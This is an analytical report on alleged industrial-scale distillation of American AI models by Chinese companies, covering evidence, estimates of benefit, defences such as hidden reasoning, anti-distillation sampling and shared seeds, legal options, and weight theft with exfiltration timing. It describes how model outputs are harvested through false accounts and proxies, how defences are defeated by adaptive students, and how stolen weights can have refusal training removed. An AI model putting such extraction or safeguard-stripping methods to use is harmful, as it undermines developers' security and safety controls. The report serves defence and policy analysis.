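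In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". For most of the companies, they list the American models involved and the skills the company wanted, but they do not publish the evidence behind the lists.

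Two months later, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

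These documents leave little doubt that the practice is common in China, but they are weaker evidence about the frontier. Most of the projects Reuters describes were small, and many aimed to produce cheap models for particular jobs, which Beijing encourages for use in manufacturing. Chinese government documents recommend distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

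### Denials and counter-charges

China's foreign ministry called the April accusation "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). It responded similarly to the September advisory, with a spokesperson crediting China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", ABC News reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporters.

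In a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's commerce ministry objected that the Americans have no evidence and ignore how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. Because training takes time, the short interval is a reasonable argument against distillation of the very latest American model, but it does not rule out distillation of earlier ones.

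After the September advisory, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use to learn from one another's models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies provided no evidence. The defence of distillation as normal practice is stronger than the denial that it happened, because the denial is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's own paper. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by The Straits Times.

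The commerce ministry also claims that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models", without naming any. At least one has done something similar. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) calls the model "trained from scratch", which is a fair description of the pretraining, but the company used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its synthetic data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. The coding tool Cursor went further and built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5.

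This differs from what Anthropic alleges. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could run the model without false accounts or proxies. If Kimi K2.5 learned some of its skills from Claude, some of them may have passed on to Inkling without Thinking Machines needing to send Claude a prompt. Even if a coalition caught and blocked one imitator, others might still gain the same skills by learning from that imitator's published model.

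### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a stronger claim than that Chinese companies distil. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. For the inference to work, four things have to be true:

1. The companies collected American models' outputs on a large scale and trained on them.
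2. They would not have gone to such lengths for a small benefit.
3. The outputs made their models much better, or much cheaper to develop.
4. Without the outputs, their own research would not have kept them close to the frontier.

The agencies give a lot of detail on the collection of outputs and hardly any on the rest. Some of the details on collection cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

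They may mean later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 until the end of the year, so GPT-5 could have contributed to a late V3. But if they do mean those versions, the list is weak evidence about the original R1, which persuaded many people that China had nearly caught up. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are on the list and came out early enough to have contributed to that model. OpenAI's o1 is missing, though it was the company's reasoning model at the time and so the obvious source of any hidden traces DeepSeek extracted.

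The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact as a teacher for K3, because a developer who has a teacher's answers still needs a long time to filter the data and do reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 and that much of it likely came from Fable, but that it comes nowhere near fully explaining the model.

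The two views are compatible if Moonshot collected Fable's answers in June and added some of them in the last weeks of training. The agencies' statement would then be true, but the data would have arrived too late to shape K3's pretraining or most of its reinforcement learning. It might still have improved some particular skills. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, so not every item on it involved getting around a restriction.

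Because of the mistakes, the lists cannot establish which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but the mistakes do not show that the campaigns never happened.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the best case that the companies' efforts to distil are evidence that distillation helps them. It argues that the accused companies are technically skilled, well funded and under fierce competition, so running these campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not help. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps, because distillation is cheap. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, and the agencies say that the companies cut their costs by sharing premium subscriptions. The leading training run of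 2025 cost about $500 million, so a company would spend $6 million even for a modest improvement. Mowshowitz likewise thinks Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little.

Whether the outputs made much difference, and whether the companies could have done without them, are harder questions.

### Estimates of the effect

Epoch AI argues that a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can keep up only by using that compute about ten times as efficiently. To close the gap, a technique must help the smaller developer more than it helps the rival. Copying ideas mostly doesn't do this, because the rival can copy ideas too. Training on a stronger model's outputs gives the smaller developer an advantage because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

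Epoch first looks at the Qwen models that learned from R1's answers. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, these distilled models did as well as ordinary models with several times as much pretraining compute. On a mathematics benchmark, they did as well as ordinary models with a hundred or more times as much. Epoch finds such a large difference between the two results suspicious, because it suggests that the gain depends heavily on the test.

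Epoch then looks for cases in which a distilled model kept up across many skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch treats sixfold as the upper limit on what distillation saved in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. If the saving were fourfold, a developer ten times behind on compute would in effect be two and a half times behind.

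That is still a large benefit, because a coalition would lose a good part of its advantage if outsiders needed only a quarter of the compute. But the evidence is patchy, as Epoch says, and converting savings in tokens or model size into savings in compute is guesswork. DeepSeek trained the Qwen students on R1's written answers, not on its full probabilities as Epoch assumes. API customers can see the answers but not the full probabilities, so the result applies to them more directly than Epoch supposed.

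Epoch gives several reasons why the effect might be smaller. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, and the gains shrink as the student gets smaller. Leading companies can also withhold their best models. Most importantly, distillation is unlikely to explain all of a model's reasoning ability, because reasoning well across many kinds of task requires reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

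Lambert thinks that distillation matters mainly early in post-training, when a developer trains the model to imitate good answers so that it picks up useful habits of reasoning. The imitation sets contain on the order of a million prompts. Developers then spend a long time generating and filtering more data and running reinforcement learning. As they have scaled up reinforcement learning, it has contributed more of the final performance, so the imitation stage contributes less.

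Lambert was replying to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. In principle, a strong model can help at that stage by grading the student's attempts. Lambert thinks such graders give messy results and that a Chinese company couldn't afford to use a model as expensive as Fable as one. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but only on a small scale, and Lambert guesses that DeepSeek was experimenting.

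Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The most advanced open projects have struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest models, and the best results often come from an unexpected smaller model. If this holds generally, a coalition that withheld its newest model would slow imitators less than it hoped, because they could learn nearly as much from an older or open one. But Lambert sees a large benefit when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead.

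Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled data gives a model a "cold start" and that most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning. If American companies cut off all access, he says, Chinese developers could pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do through data vendors such as Scale and Mercor. They could also have a model attempt each problem many times and train on the best attempts. He points out that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model from a pretrained base by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions. This worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly.

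Millidge openly says that Zyphra also distils, so he has an interest in the practice looking harmless. DeepSeek's own results weaken his argument, since a 32B Qwen model did far better after learning from R1 than after reinforcement learning without a teacher. DeepSeek succeeded without worked solutions, but with a much larger base model, so a developer with a weaker base may depend much more on a teacher.

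Another difficulty is that American models may be helping with what Millidge calls the real bottleneck in reinforcement learning, which is building varied tasks and graders that the model cannot cheat. Anthropic says that distillers aim, among other things, to have Claude generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that reinforcement learning needs. If so, losing access to American models would hurt these developers more than Millidge allows. How much more depends on whether they could generate equally good tasks with their own models, and neither Millidge nor Anthropic gives evidence on that.

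CNAS makes the fullest case that the threat is serious. A developer can have a stronger model write training data, show its reasoning, clean data and grade attempts, so distillation can help at every stage of training. The gains also compound, because a model that starts reinforcement learning with more skill solves more of the problems, learns from harder examples and can write better data for the next model's pretraining. The stronger model runs on the American company's computers, so the Chinese company saves its own scarce chips for other things. Lambert agrees with this last point and describes API access as a way for anyone to buy more compute.

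Some of the numbers that CNAS cites don't support its case. R1's whole set of imitation data was about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the three companies Anthropic named would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", even if divided among them. An equal division gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set. The actual division was far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek got at most 4 billion tokens, less than R1's set, and Lambert thinks this will have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

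CNAS also points out that China has no strong industry supplying expert-written data, which suggests that its developers depend on American models instead. The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, reports the same weakness. One team there had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. But the blog argues that the shortage is easy to fix, because selling data is a simple business that will grow once there is demand, so a complete cut-off from American models would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax most, since companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have data from their other products.

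Officials and industry insiders disagree in much the same way. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cheung (2026) strongly criticizes the practice in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* but concludes that its role is "not decisive".

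| Who | Estimate of the effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA, CISA and FBI | The core of Chinese development | Scale and sophistication of the campaigns |
| CNAS | Significant, but not directly measurable | Helps at every stage, and gains compound |
| Epoch AI | Several-fold saving in compute, short of tenfold | Distilled models compared with ordinary ones |
| Lambert | Useful, and shrinking | Reinforcement learning now does more of the work |
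| Millidge | Helpful, far from the main driver | Developers could replace the data |
| Interconnected | A cut-off would be a temporary setback | The data shortage is easy to fix |

The middle of this range seems the most plausible. Distillation probably saves followers a good deal of compute and time, especially on skills that are new to them. The claim that it is the core of their development has the least support. Inkling is a useful comparison because its developer, Thinking Machines, has described how it was trained. According to Raschka's summary, post-training began with synthetic answers from open-weight teacher models, including Kimi K2.5, but most of its compute went to reinforcement learning. In that stage, Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million of Inkling's own attempts at problems, nearly twice the number of exchanges that Anthropic counted for the three Chinese companies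 together.

### Telling distillation apart from the followers' own progress

Accusers most often quote the number of exchanges, which is a poor guide to the effect of distillation. A developer may use an exchange to train a model, check data, grade an answer or get other work done. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Those exchanges may have helped MiniMax's engineers without training its models. Proxy services mix in other customers' requests, which could make the counts too high, while undetected accounts and traffic through other companies' cloud platforms would make them too low.

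Even tokens that reach the training data vary widely in value. Lambert notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers often can't predict. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. This is 25 times the roughly 4 billion tokens it took to distil R1, but only about 0.2 per cent of the 45 trillion on which Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling. More exchanges also don't always lead to a stronger model. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, but Moonshot went on to release what Mowshowitz expected to be the strongest open model.

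A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got several Chinese models to stop giving their usual self-descriptions. Cheung reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests that the training data included outputs from Claude and OpenAI's models, though developers may not have collected them deliberately, because the web is full of chatbot-written text. Bessent has said that the US government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. That would be better evidence of copying if the government published it, but it would still not measure how much the Chinese models benefited.

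Patterns of strength and weakness are no more conclusive. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but lagged well behind in mathematics and tests of cyber skills, which could suggest distillation. But CNAS points out that a company that put its limited resources into commercially useful skills would produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz observes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. This counts against a sudden jump from distilling Fable, but it does not show how much earlier distillation contributed to the trend.

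The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the data distilled from American models and compare the results. CNAS explains that outsiders cannot do this for a frontier model because they would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller controlled experiments are possible, but the results may not carry over to larger models or newer training methods.

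An interruption in supply could serve as a rough test. If American companies cut off one group of Chinese developers much more effectively than another, and the first group then fell behind, distillation would look important. Interconnected distinguishes independent developers from those inside large technology companies, which suggests two groups to compare, although the agencies' inclusion of Alibaba blurs that division. The test would take many months, and a developer that had lost access to Claude could still learn from open models.

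Anthropic may be better placed to estimate the effect of distillation than anyone outside the accused companies. It watched MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model, so it knows roughly which skills the company was after and when. If the finished model improved much more in those skills than in others, compared with MiniMax's previous model and with rivals that had not distilled Claude, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect. Anthropic's post contains no such comparison. The Chinese developers could measure the effect themselves by leaving the data from American models out of a smaller training run, but they have little reason to publish a result showing how much they depended on it.

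## Limiting what outsiders can learn from a model in use

A coalition that trains a frontier model will want its members to use it widely, but anyone who gets hold of its answers can train a rival model on them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) points out that distillation copies what customers pay for, the ability to turn questions into good answers. Blocking all use would prevent this copying, but the members would then get nothing for their money.

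The developer cannot easily tell the two uses apart either. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists common ways of extracting data to train another model in its *Issue Brief* (2026), such as asking for worked solutions or having the model grade other answers, and notes that each has innocent uses. A student may want to see the steps of a proof, and a company may want a second opinion on its own chatbot's replies.

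### Checking customers

The most direct measure is to find out who the customers are and watch for unusual behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the American agencies' September advisory lists signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that hit their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in step. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a whole company.

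A firm that has Claude test its software every night might show some of the same signs. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too, and that some could make American companies less competitive (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A coalition would know its members better than a company knows its customers, but it would still have to check every hospital, university and start-up its members gave access to.

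### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the most valuable outputs for a distiller, so developers have stopped showing them in full. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a small student model still learned a good deal from summaries.

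In a long conversation, the model needs the reasoning from its earlier replies, so Anthropic sends that reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's program returns it with the next request. According to an Anthropic help page, with the newest models only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes it harder for distillers to move the reasoning they have collected to new accounts after a ban. If a colleague with an unlinked account takes over a conversation, the model continues without the earlier reasoning, so the next reply may be slower and use more tokens.

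This was one of several measures Anthropic described in October 2026. It also trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block attempts to extract reasoning. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and it now charges persistent offenders even for the queries it blocks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data.

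The difference between 90 and 99 per cent matters a lot. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax's campaign collected 130–325 billion tokens. A 90 per cent cut would leave 13–33 billion, at least twice the 6.4 billion in R1's imitation set, while a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.3–3.3 billion, at most about half of that set. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the 90–99 per cent range, and the company can only count the extraction it detects.

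Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that is a rate per request, a company with a billion legitimate requests a day could still block up to a million of them. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The token total is several times the 160–400 billion that Lambert's rate implies for the three campaigns Anthropic exposed in February. Distillation may have grown since then, but some of the lost traffic was probably ordinary use, because proxy services also carry ordinary customers' requests.

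Jiang tested the effect of showing users only a model's final answer. He had a Qwen model with 14 billion weights answer 10,000 questions in mathematics, code and general conversation, and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on its responses. Trained on the full responses, the smaller model scored 67.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Trained on the final answers alone, it scored 31.4 per cent. Of the nine defences he tried, this was the only one with a large effect, but it had no effect on code. Jiang suggests this is because a program already contains the reasoning needed to write it.

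The student had scored 68.4 per cent before any training, so even the full answers taught it no mathematics, and the defences had no learning to prevent. A distiller whose model fell to 31.4 per cent would discard it and keep the original. The result suggests that training on bare answers can teach a capable model to skip steps it used to take. Allouah and colleagues provide better evidence that hiding reasoning slows an outsider, because their weak student learned far more about school problems from reasoning traces than from answers alone.

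Jiang also found that removing the reasoning cut the teacher's score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, which he treats as a severe cost to legitimate users. But his program removed the reasoning after the teacher had finished writing, so the answers should have been as good as before. More likely, the program often extracted the wrong piece of text or left the answer in a form that the grader could not read. If so, the student trained on many wrong or unreadable answers, and the 31.4 per cent also overstates the protection. Users of a commercial product would still get the answer but could not check how the model reached it.

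### Answers that teach less

A model can usually give a good answer in many ways, and some teach a student more than others. A developer can make the model favour those that teach less. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $v(x,y)$ for how much a student would learn from that answer. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on how far the model may depart from its original behaviour, the best defence is

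$$\pi_{\text{def}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y')}}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger defence. Suppose a model gives a full worked solution 80 per cent of the time and a terse one 20 per cent of the time, and that $v$ is 1 for the full solution and 0 for the terse one. With $\lambda = 2$, the full solution becomes the less likely of the two, at 35 per cent.

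The developer does not know which student the distiller will train, so it has to estimate $v$ with a small stand-in model. Anti-distillation sampling does this at every token, raising the probability of tokens that would set the stand-in's training back. Libon and colleagues report that, within the range where the teacher stays useful, it lowers the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent. It also takes a lot of computation. Allouah and colleagues give an overhead of about 2.9 times the teacher's computing time for the leading method and 1.6 times for their own.

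Cruder methods did worse in Jiang's tests. When the teacher gave deliberately wrong answers to 30 per cent of questions, its mathematics score fell from 78.4 to about 60 per cent, while the student's fell by about one point. Having another model rephrase the answers lowered the teacher's code score by about a tenth and barely affected the student. Since the student was not learning much in any case, these results show little about how well the methods protect a model, but they do show that the methods make its answers worse for users.

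The agencies propose altering answers only for suspected distillers. A developer could limit the depth of reasoning, vary its style, or switch these accounts to a weaker model without telling them. This spares most users, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out. A country that joined a coalition for guaranteed access would be unlikely to accept that. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs, but Jiang considers the noise needed for generated text impractically large.

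Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a defence that makes nobody's individual answers worse. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, asking the same question twice usually produces two different answers. The random choices depend on a number called the seed, which is normally new for each request. Diao and colleagues instead sort questions into groups by topic and set the seed to

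$$s = S(i, n_i)$$

where $i$ is the topic group, $n_i$ is the number of questions the account has asked in that group, and $S$ is a secret function that never gives the same seed for two different pairs. A single account gets a new seed every time and notices nothing. But two accounts that each ask their third question in the same group share a seed, and if the questions are alike, they get much the same answer. A distiller with many accounts therefore collects many near-copies.

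When a distiller asks $T$ questions from each of $K$ accounts, the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new questions normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Under the simplest version of the defence, which ignores the content of the questions, it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A distiller with fifty accounts then learns no more than with one, and the gap is about seven times as large as it would be without the defence. In the full version, with $N$ topic groups, the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, so the defence works only if there are fewer groups than accounts. Diao and colleagues accept that the defence would be less effective against someone copying a wide range of skills.

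They tested it with a large Qwen model as the teacher.

| Student and test | Before training (%) | After ordinary distillation (%) | After distillation with the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
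| Qwen2.5-7B, code (HumanEval) | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The defence removed between 19 and 44 per cent of the gain. The test favoured the defence, because the distiller asked each question in ten different wordings, which made near-copies likely. In a separate test with image models, the defence had little effect unless the accounts shared nearly all of their randomness.

The burden falls on organisations with many accounts. Diao and colleagues mention academic evaluators and suggest giving them a separate form of access. A government ministry would have the same problem. If two officials asked the model the same question to check each other's work, they could get the same wrong answer, and each would take the match as confirmation.

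How well any of these defences works depends on the opponent. Libon and colleagues found that whether anti-distillation sampling looked effective depended on the resources and access they assumed the distiller had. In most published tests, including Jiang's, the distiller is assumed to ask each question once and train on whatever answer comes back. Allouah and colleagues found that student models which adapted to the leading defences scored roughly 50 per cent higher than the usual tests had suggested. The published figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the protection these defences give, especially against well-funded developers with skilled researchers. Libon and colleagues worry that lawyers and policymakers will rely on defences tested only against weak opponents.

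### Restricting release and sharing intelligence

Withholding a model from general release offers stronger protection, because distillers can't collect its answers to train on. Anthropic already does something like this by limiting Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations. When Anthropic releases a model to everyone, distillers can start at once, as MiniMax did. Restricting release for six months would delay them by about that long, or by less if distilling from older or open models often works nearly as well, as Lambert argues.

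People without access lose all the benefit of the model and pay nothing towards its training. A coalition could withhold only the riskiest functions, such as finding software flaws, and release the rest. This protects a skill only as far as it can be separated from others, and finding flaws probably depends heavily on a general ability to read and write code. The protection also weakens as more organisations qualify for access, since any of them could pass on the model's answers or resell its account.

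If only one developer tightens its checks, distillers can move to another. Anthropic has therefore asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures. The agencies recommend that companies share internet addresses, query volumes and timing patterns so that they can recognise a campaign spread over several services. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Toner favours sharing because it also helps against other kinds of misuse. The only drawback for users is some loss of privacy. Members of a multinational coalition would need common rules, because a reseller in the least careful country could undo the others' checks.

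### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the American developers' main complaint is breach of contract. Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the Chinese companies had violated their terms of service by using the outputs to train competing models. A breach justifies closing an account, but suing is harder. The developer would have to show who was behind accounts opened under false names or bought from a reseller, and then enforce a judgment in China.

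Copyright gives developers only a weak claim over a model's output. American law protects only works with a human author, so text that a model writes by itself probably has no copyright. Developers' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the output.

Trade-secret law is more promising. Toner thinks that distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets one developer recreate another's training data. The law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so the argument seems stronger for hidden reasoning than for the answers that developers sell to the public. Encrypting the reasoning may therefore strengthen a developer's legal claim as well as make the reasoning harder to copy.

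A developer would also need evidence of copying. Diao and colleagues cite research on watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer builds into its model's text. A student model that trains on such text picks up traces of the pattern, even if only a small part of its training data was watermarked. These traces could help prove a case, but only after the distiller had the capability.

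### American government action

Governments can punish companies that private lawsuits cannot easily reach. After the White House's accusations in April, Bessent wrote on 23 July that when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain American goods and technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had added no Chinese developer of open-weight models to the list over distillation. According to The Straits Times, when Reuters asked about the issue on 17 November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent's.

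Congress has focused on who may buy the resulting models. Zhou describes a House bill of 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, that would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models and software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, including models distilled from theirs. Neither was law in mid-October. They would take some American customers away from the Chinese companies but would not stop the companies from distilling. Zhou notes that Sacks, who accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, has suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for government action.

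The strictest rule so far concerns chips. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed an American licence to provide companies based in China with large amounts of advanced computing power. Some operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### How much the measures keep in

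The first sign that the defences are working comes from Z.AI. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, and Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model and claims that it matches models about three times its size.

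Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences to slow updates to existing models in the near term, and the chip rule to slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. People familiar with Moonshot expect its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. Nobody has offered a similar estimate of the effect of losing access to American models' answers. Because the chip rule took effect less than six weeks after Anthropic announced its defences, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused any later delays.

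For a coalition, the measures compare roughly as follows.

| Measure | What it keeps from outsiders | What members give up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | Much of the large-scale collection, if Anthropic's figures are right | Some privacy, and an occasional blocked request |
| Hiding reasoning | Much of what a weak student could learn about mathematics, less about code | The chance to check how the model reached an answer |
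| Altering everyone's answers | Uncertain, and less against a skilled distiller | Accuracy, and extra computing power |
| Shared seeds across accounts | A fifth to two-fifths of a student's gain in favourable tests | Independent answers for large organisations |
| Sharing intelligence | Depends on how many providers take part | Some privacy |
| Restricting release | Nearly everything the model could teach, while the restriction holds | All use by those left out |

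Altering everyone's answers looks like the worst option, since it burdens every member and the likeliest distillers are best placed to overcome it. Checks, hidden reasoning and shared intelligence burden members little and can be combined. They protect coding ability least well, because a distiller can learn much of what went into writing a program from the finished program. Coding was also among the main abilities that Moonshot and MiniMax wanted from Claude, and members would want it from a coalition's model too.

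## Theft of model weights

The defences against distillation all limit what customers can see of a model or do with it, and copying the weights gets around them all. A thief needs no accounts, can see the model's full reasoning, and can ask as many questions as the available chips allow. Distillation takes weeks or months and produces a student model that resembles its teacher in some respects, while a thief has the whole model as soon as the copy is complete. But the stolen copy stays the same while the developer goes on building better models.

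A thief could also obtain capabilities that the developer does not sell. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic runs more classifiers alongside Fable to block dangerous requests, but a thief could run the stolen weights without them. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, which builds that safeguard into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove it and redistribute the model. Anthropic also has a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders cannot distil Model 2 because they cannot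 send it prompts, but its weights could still be stolen.

### How long the copying takes

The file's size gives the developer some protection. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report from an American think tank on which most later work builds, puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and expects them to grow substantially. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then 2.8 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so copying a file of $S$ bytes over a line that carries $B$ bits a second takes

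$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

seconds.

| Speed of the outgoing line | Time to copy 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 6 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 26 days |

A copy of the weights could leave overnight at a gigabit a second, but would take almost a month at 10 megabits a second. A cap on outgoing data therefore gives security staff more time to notice a theft, but only helps if somebody is monitoring the traffic. Anthropic lists such caps first among the ten controls in its February 2026 risk report, and explains that they make copying weights slower and easier to detect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to increase the time covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years.

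Caps on data leaving a data centre are practical because text is tiny compared with weights. A token takes up roughly four bytes, so a service that writes a million tokens a second sends out about 32 megabits a second, a thirtieth of what a gigabit line can carry. But a cap doesn't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though he expected developers to confine them to data centres.

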